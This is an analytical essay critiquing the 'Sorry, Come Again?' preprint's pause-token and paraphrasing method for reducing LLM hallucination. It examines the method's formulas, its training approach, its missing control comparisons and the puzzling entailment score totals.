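Rawte and colleagues argue that the best place for a pause is between clauses. Because clause boundaries are hard to detect automatically, they use a simpler method, in which a program labels each word's part of speech and the pauses go after conjunctions. In "The mayor resigned and the council chose a successor", the pauses would come after "and".

Conjunctions don't reliably mark clauses. The "and" in "research and development" joins two nouns, so a pause there would split a phrase, and many clauses have no conjunction. The Boston Tea Party question contains the clause "that were associated with the Boston Tea Party", but "that" is a relative pronoun, so a strict reading of the rule would give the question no pauses. The caption to the paper's illustration mentions a "conjunct PP", and PP normally means a prepositional phrase, which would put the pauses in different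 places. In the paper's description of the full pipeline, the pauses are also inserted before the prompt is paraphrased, so the paraphrasing model would have to preserve them.

The general idea of pausing at boundaries has since gained some support. *Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four placements with the same number of pauses, using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. The figures are average scores on five mathematics tests and four coding tests.

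| Placement during fine-tuning | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|
| No pauses | 51.4 | 65.2 |
| Ends of reasoning steps or lines of code | 53.9 | 67.7 |
| Between prompt and response | 50.5 | 66.6 |
| Random places in the response | 49.7 | 65.3 |
| Before words the model found unlikely | 46.4 | 66.9 |

Only the boundary placement helped in both subjects. It also outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on average in every other model the team tested, with gains of 1.7 to 6.3 points in mathematics. But these pauses were in the worked training answers, not in the prompts, and they marked the ends of whole steps, whereas a conjunction often falls in the middle of a thought. The evidence therefore supports the principle behind SCA's rule, pausing at boundaries, more than it supports pausing at conjunctions.

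Kim and colleagues tested models on mathematics, coding and general ability, Begin and colleagues on retrieval, and Galashov and colleagues on word prediction and standard tests. These studies concern reasoning, and none of them measured how often a model hallucinates facts.

### How many pauses

Rawte and colleagues read the 2023 study as finding that about ten pauses generally work best, with some variation by task. The published scores don't fully support this. When both stages of training included pauses, using 50 gave higher scores than using 10 on six of the nine tests, including both tests of fact recall, though some of the differences are tiny. Using ten gave better results for mathematics and everyday knowledge.

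SCA instead sets the number from the text before each pause. It uses what Rawte and colleagues call abstractness, which combines the formality and concreteness scores from their analysis of wording:

Abstractness = (δ₁ × formality + δ₂ × concreteness) ÷ number of words

A high score leads to two pauses, a medium score to five and a low score to ten. The ranges are based on the mean and standard deviation of the scores, but the paper gives neither the cut-off points nor the coefficients. The printed formula has δ₁ in both places, presumably by mistake.

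Suppose both coefficients are 1, and a chunk of text has a formality of 60 and a concreteness of 3. If it has 10 words, its abstractness is 63 ÷ 10 = 6.3. If it has 30 words, its abstractness is 63 ÷ 30 = 2.1. Raising the 10-word chunk's concreteness from 3 to 5, the top of the scale, only increases its score to 6.5. Adding one word to the original 10-word chunk lowers its score to 5.7.

With these coefficients, the formula's result depends mostly on the number of words and somewhat on formality. Only very uneven coefficients could change this. In SCA's data, the standard deviation is 12.1 for formality and 0.22 for concreteness, so concreteness would need a coefficient 55 times as large as formality's to have the same influence.

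The formula's "abstractness" score is also misnamed, because concrete text scores high and therefore gets few pauses. The resulting rule is reasonable enough, since long, vague passages get the most pauses. The caption to the illustration, however, ties the number of pauses to concreteness alone.

In Galashov and colleagues' method, the model can either answer at each step or output a "don't know" token, which gives it another pause, up to three in all. This raised the GSM8K score only slightly over fixed pauses, from 53.2% to 53.9%, but it showed where the model used more pauses. It usually used few after a fragment such as "didn", where the next token is obvious, and more after plural nouns such as "students" and "projects", which many different words can follow. Setting the number of pauses by the length of the preceding text would miss that difference.

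### Reverse proxy-tuning

To teach models to use the pauses, Rawte and colleagues wanted a method that needed fewer computing resources than ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights. A common alternative, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights fixed and learns a small correction to some of them, as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 8, this means training about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. QLoRA also compresses the fixed weights, and QALoRA takes the compression into account during training. The researchers considered even these methods too resource-intensive for a change as small as adding pauses.

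In their alternative, reverse proxy-tuning, they first tune only the last layer of a small language model on question answering. They then use the small model to tune a large one, again changing only the last layer. This reverses knowledge distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher" model.

The other half of the name comes from Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. Their method never changes the large model. It runs two versions of a small model alongside it, one tuned and one untuned, and adds the difference between their scores for each possible next token:

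Adjusted score = large model's score + tuned small model's score − untuned small model's score

Suppose the large model gives a conspiracy theory a score of 3 and the true answer a score of 2. Tuning has changed the small model's score for the conspiracy theory from 2 to 1, and its score for the true answer from 1 to 3. Adding these changes, −1 and +2, to the large model's scores gives 2 and 4, so the true answer now scores higher. Using small Llama 2 models this way closed 88% of the gap between the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 92.3% of the adjusted answers were truthful, compared with 85.8% for the chat version. Liu and colleagues suggest that leaving the large model's weights unchanged may preserve more of its knowledge.

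SCA's version of proxy-tuning loses two advantages of the original. Proxy-tuning subtracts the untuned small model's output scores, so it mainly transfers the effect of tuning to the large model. In SCA's version, the large model learns directly from the small one and may also pick up its mistakes, which is a concern for a method meant to reduce hallucination. Proxy-tuning also needs only a model's output scores, whereas training the last layer, like computing attribution scores, requires access to the model's weights.

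Rawte and colleagues call the only layer they train the output layer in one place and the last hidden layer in another, which leaves unclear how much it can learn. An output layer turns each finished vector into word scores, so training it can't change how the model gathers information from the pauses. Training the last hidden layer could, but only at the very end of the computation. In either case, the vector that represents [PAUSE] at the model's input would apparently stay at its starting value, since everything else is frozen. Goyal and colleagues trained that vector along with the rest of the model.

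Other details of the training are missing or inconsistent:

- **Data.** The text names CommonsenseQA as the dataset for all fine-tuning, while the diagram of reverse proxy-tuning names SQuAD. CommonsenseQA has short questions about everyday knowledge, and SQuAD supplies a passage to read, so they would give a model very different practice with pauses.
- **Comparison methods.** The text lists QLoRA and QALoRA, but the results table lists LoRA and QALoRA.
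- **Settings.** The authors report five passes through the data, a learning rate of 0.001, the AdamW optimizer, a dropout probability of 0.1, a batch size of 1, and two layers of sizes 768 and 600. They do not name the small model or give the formula by which it teaches the large one.

Even a clear gain from such training would not show that the model uses its pauses for extra computation. Kim and colleagues trained a small transformer on one set of number sequences and then on another. When the second stage included pauses, the model learned the new set equally well but forgot much less of the old one, ending with an error on the old set near 1.5 instead of about 6. They conclude that pauses can help by preserving earlier learning during fine-tuning, an effect that doesn't depend on having pauses in the prompt later. This probably matters less for SCA, which leaves most weights unchanged,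 but it could affect a comparison with LoRA.

Some members of the SCA team thought that showing a model examples in the prompt might work about as well as fine-tuning, but they had no time to test it. Results from newer models make that more plausible. Claude Opus 4.5 got 45% of competition mathematics problems right when it had to answer without writing out any reasoning. It got 51% when the problem was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, and repeating the problem several times worked equally well. The model had no special training for this experiment, only ten worked examples in the prompt. It solved about 91% of the same problems when it could reason in writing, so for mathematics at least, filler tokens help much less than written reasoning.

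## What the experiments reported and what they can show

Rawte and colleagues join the two halves of SCA in a pipeline called ACTIVATOR. A user enters a prompt, and the pipeline adds pauses, writes paraphrases and picks the one with the highest comprehension score for the language model to answer. The group's web-based fact check from 2023 then compares each sentence of the answer with search results, and the pipeline returns an entailment score. They say they automated the process for people who know nothing about formality or concreteness. As they describe it, however, the pipeline does not try another paraphrase when the score is poor, so the fact check does not improve the answer.

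In 2023, the fact check picked out doubtful sentences for a person to review, but in ACTIVATOR nobody reviews them, and the scores are the evidence that SCA works. The authors do not use their Hallucination Vulnerability Index, which depends on human labels. They had such labels for answers to the original prompts but describe none for answers produced with SCA.

### The reported scores

The table below gives the main results for the four kinds of hallucination in SCA-90K. Each cell shows the support score, which should rise, followed by the refute score, which should fall. The last column averages the four published figures.

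| Prompt and training | Person | Location | Number | Time | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 0.63 / 0.54 | 0.52 / 0.55 | 0.22 / 0.89 | 0.29 / 0.65 | 0.415 / 0.658 |
| Chosen paraphrase | 0.65 / 0.26 | 0.59 / 0.28 | 0.36 / 0.36 | 0.44 / 0.56 | 0.510 / 0.365 |
| Paraphrase and pauses, LoRA | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.61 / 0.25 | 0.53 / 0.29 | 0.59 / 0.29 | 0.608 / 0.255 |
| Paraphrase and pauses, QALoRA | 0.72 / 0.21 | 0.62 / 0.22 | 0.58 / 0.32 | 0.62 / 0.31 | 0.635 / 0.265 |
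| Paraphrase and pauses, reverse proxy-tuning | 0.86 / 0.12 | 0.77 / 0.18 | 0.69 / 0.26 | 0.68 / 0.23 | 0.750 / 0.198 |

Average support rises from 0.415 to 0.51 with the paraphrase, and to 0.75 with pauses and reverse proxy-tuning added, so about 70% of the gain comes at the last step. But refute scores fall by 0.29 with the paraphrase and by another 0.17 at the last step, so nearly two-thirds of that improvement comes with the paraphrase. "Sorry, Come Again?" bases its conclusions on support and doesn't discuss this difference.

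The paraphrasing results also fit poorly with the group's analysis of wording. The group used that analysis to recommend more concrete prompts to prevent invented people and wrong locations, but paraphrasing raised support most for numbers (by 0.14) and times (by 0.15). This may be only because those two categories started lowest and had the most room to rise.

### Missing comparisons

The last step both adds pauses and fine-tunes the model. Isolating the effect of the pauses would require comparing it with a model given the same training without them, but the table has no row for such a model. It also has no row for pauses added to the original prompt.

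The choice of training method clearly matters by itself. The LoRA and reverse proxy-tuning rows both combine the chosen paraphrase with pauses, but their average support is 0.61 and 0.75. This difference of 0.14 is larger than the 0.10 that LoRA and pauses together add to paraphrasing alone. It is also strange, because reverse proxy-tuning changes only the last layer, which gives a model little or no opportunity to learn to use the pauses, while LoRA can adjust weights throughout. If the pauses produced most of the gain, we would expect LoRA to score higher. LoRA may have been at a disadvantage because the paper lists a single set of training settings, including the learning rate, for all the techniques.

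Other researchers have run the control that SCA lacks, which is fine-tuning without pauses. *Think Before You Speak*, the source of SCA's pauses, included it, as did *Learning to Insert [PAUSE] Tokens for Better Reasoning* (2025), which puts pauses where a model is least confident about the next token. With models of 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, its method beat ordinary fine-tuning by up to 4.7 percentage points on school mathematics and 3.4 on a coding test. So pauses can improve on fine-tuning alone, at least for reasoning. These gains aren't directly comparable with SCA's 0.24, because a support score is not an accuracy rate, but they give little reason to attribute the whole 0.24 to the pauses.

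The paraphrasing step needs its own control, a paraphrase picked at random. Without one, the second row doesn't show whether the benefit came from choosing well or from any rewording. Cho and colleagues in effect ran this control on GPT-4o by paraphrasing every question once, with no selection. Accuracy fell in nine of their 16 test settings and rose in seven, with changes ranging from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 2.8. If SCA's gain of 0.095 is real, it probably depends on the selection, or on weaker models benefiting more from rewording.

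Running the original prompts a second time would also help. Rawte and colleagues do not say which answers each column covers, but one natural reading is that the person column covers prompts whose first answers contained an invented person. If a model gets a certain kind of question wrong half the time, more or less at random, it will be right on about half of the questions it missed when asked them again in exactly the same words. If the prompts were selected this way, the second row would therefore show an apparent improvement even if paraphrasing did nothing.

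### What the support score measures

An entailment model's scores for support, refutation and "not enough information", which the table calls neutral, normally add up to 1. The published scores add up to much more. For persons with the original prompt, they are 0.63, 0.54 and 0.78, which total 1.95. The totals in the other cells run from 1.36 to 1.88, and the authors don't explain why they exceed 1.

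One possible explanation is that the program compares each generated sentence with 20 sentences from the web and keeps the highest score of each kind. A claim could then score 0.63 for support from one web sentence and 0.54 for contradiction from another. If so, a higher support score might mean only that the search found one closer match.

The totals matter because they change from row to row. The person scores add up to 1.50 with the chosen paraphrase and 1.77 with the full method. Dividing each support score by its total gives 0.32, 0.43 and 0.49 for the three stages, instead of the published 0.63, 0.65 and 0.86. Paraphrasing then accounts for about two-thirds of the gain for persons, compared with less than a tenth in the published scores. The paper doesn't establish that this rescaling is right, but readers can't tell which part of SCA works without knowing what the scores represent.

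The neutral scores are a problem in themselves. Under the full method, number hallucinations have an average support score of 0.69 and a neutral score of 0.79. By the group's 2023 rule for flagging sentences, a typical sentence in that category might still need human review.

In ACTIVATOR, the web search apparently starts from the chosen paraphrase, so rewording the prompt can change both the answer and the evidence used to check it. A paraphrase that works better as a search query could raise the support score even if the answer stayed the same.

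Because the fact check looks for evidence close to the prompt, it also favors answers that stay close to the prompt. The prompts are true news tweets, so the check will find plenty of support for an answer that mostly restates the tweet. Fine-tuning could encourage such answers. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test with answers of a few words, and training on it might lead a model to write less and include fewer details that could be wrong. That would reduce hallucination in a sense, as the vaguer wording in the group's 2023 repairs did, but it would have little to do with comprehension. "Sorry, Come Again?" reports neither the length of the answers nor the number of claims in them.

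In the FACTOID paper, also posted in March 2024, Rawte and other members of the same team argue that conventional entailment methods are inadequate for detecting hallucination. A sentence can be supported by another that is false, and a lack of support may only mean that the two texts discuss different things. A standard entailment model classed their example about Obama and Ukraine as supported, so an error of this kind would count as a success in SCA's results. They report that their replacement detector is 40% more accurate on average (30% in the paper's list of contributions). It reached only 66% on muddled timelines, its weakest category, and SCA's scores for time come from the older method.

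The group could have checked the support score against people's judgments with little extra work, because crowd workers had already labelled the 52,500 answers to the original prompts. Comparing those labels with the automatic scores would have shown how often the two agree. The published totals don't suggest close agreement. Workers found about a third as many wrong numbers as wrong times, yet numbers have the highest refute score in the table. These results could still be consistent if each column covers only the answers in its own category.

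Cho and colleagues carried out such a check for their study of rewriting. Their score combines a verdict from GPT-4o with two measures of overlap between the answer and a reference answer. They compared it with human labels on 1,000 held-out examples, and it ranked the right answer above the wrong one about 97% of the time. They also repeated the judging with other models, and the verdicts agreed in about 90% of cases. Their method has the advantage of using questions with known answers, which news tweets don't provide.

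### One average for 21 models

Rawte and colleagues describe the results as an average over all 21 models. They give no scores for individual models, no number of prompts and no measure of spread. Without these, readers can't tell whether a small difference, such as the 0.03 between LoRA and QALoRA, is more than chance. They call the gains for numbers and times under those two methods "significant" but report no statistical test.

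It is also unclear how they could have produced such an average. Applying three training methods to 21 models would take 63 fine-tuning runs. Two of the models are GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and nobody outside OpenAI could train their last layers in the way the paper describes. The abstract mentions fine-tuning only "an LLM". That wording may be loose, or the lower rows of the table may cover fewer models than the upper ones. If they do, part of the difference between rows comes from comparing different models.

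Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which models to use, because the paper's list gives no sizes or versions for most of them and some of its references are wrong. The reference for MPT is to a paper on a training technique, the one for T0 is to a paper on meta-learning, and the one for MoMo is to an encoder for text and images.

An average also hides the differences between models that SCA is supposed to exploit. In their study of mathematics problems, Han and colleagues found that a single paraphrase helped the weakest model and hurt the strongest. An average over models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could therefore rise while the best ones got worse. Testing the claim that each model has its own best phrasing would require a different experiment, in which each model also answers the paraphrases chosen for the others. If a model did just as well with another model's paraphrase, the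 extra computation of scoring words for each model would be unnecessary.

### The evidence about comprehension

Sheth and coauthors conclude that models hallucinate less because they comprehend their prompts better. Their results table doesn't include comprehension scores, so it can't show whether prompt versions with higher scores led to better-supported answers.

"Sorry, Come Again?" instead includes attribution plots for 11 models. According to the captions, the phrase "Boston Tea" gets a higher importance score in every model after pauses are added. All 11 plots concern that one phrase, and none shows whether the model's answer was correct. Two of the 11 models, GPT-Neo and phi-2, are not among the 21 in the main experiment.

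"Sorry, Come Again?" describes its work as preliminary and acknowledges that even the most comprehensible prompt may not eliminate hallucination completely. It also notes that the wording measures overlap, that the choice of attribution method is uncertain, and that the alternative of showing examples in the prompt was not tested. These limits are fair but mostly concern the design of the method. The paper does not mention the missing control runs or the odd totals, which are more serious obstacles to believing the results.

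### Publication and later tests

SCA appears never to have passed peer review. DBLP, a computer science bibliography, lists the paper by Rawte and colleagues only as a 2024 preprint. The first author's page in the ACL Anthology, *Vipula Rawte*, lists her papers from language-processing conferences and workshops, but not SCA. It does include the 2023 paper that introduced HILT and three papers on hallucination from a May 2025 workshop. One of those three, *FACTOID* (Rawte, Tonmoy and colleagues, 2025), criticizes entailment checks, although SCA uses one. Reviewers would probably have asked SCA for a table row for prompts without pauses, but peer review would not have guaranteed sound results. The HILT paper appeared at a major conference with the errors described earlier.

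No one, including the original group, appears to have published a replication of SCA or a test of the full method on models from 2025 or 2026. Later studies cover parts of it. Cho and colleagues tested whether rewriting prompts reduces hallucination but used no pauses, and the later studies of pause training did not measure hallucination. An outside team could not run SCA on the leading commercial models because their weights are closed. It could use open-weight models, but it would first have to choose the details that the paper leaves out.
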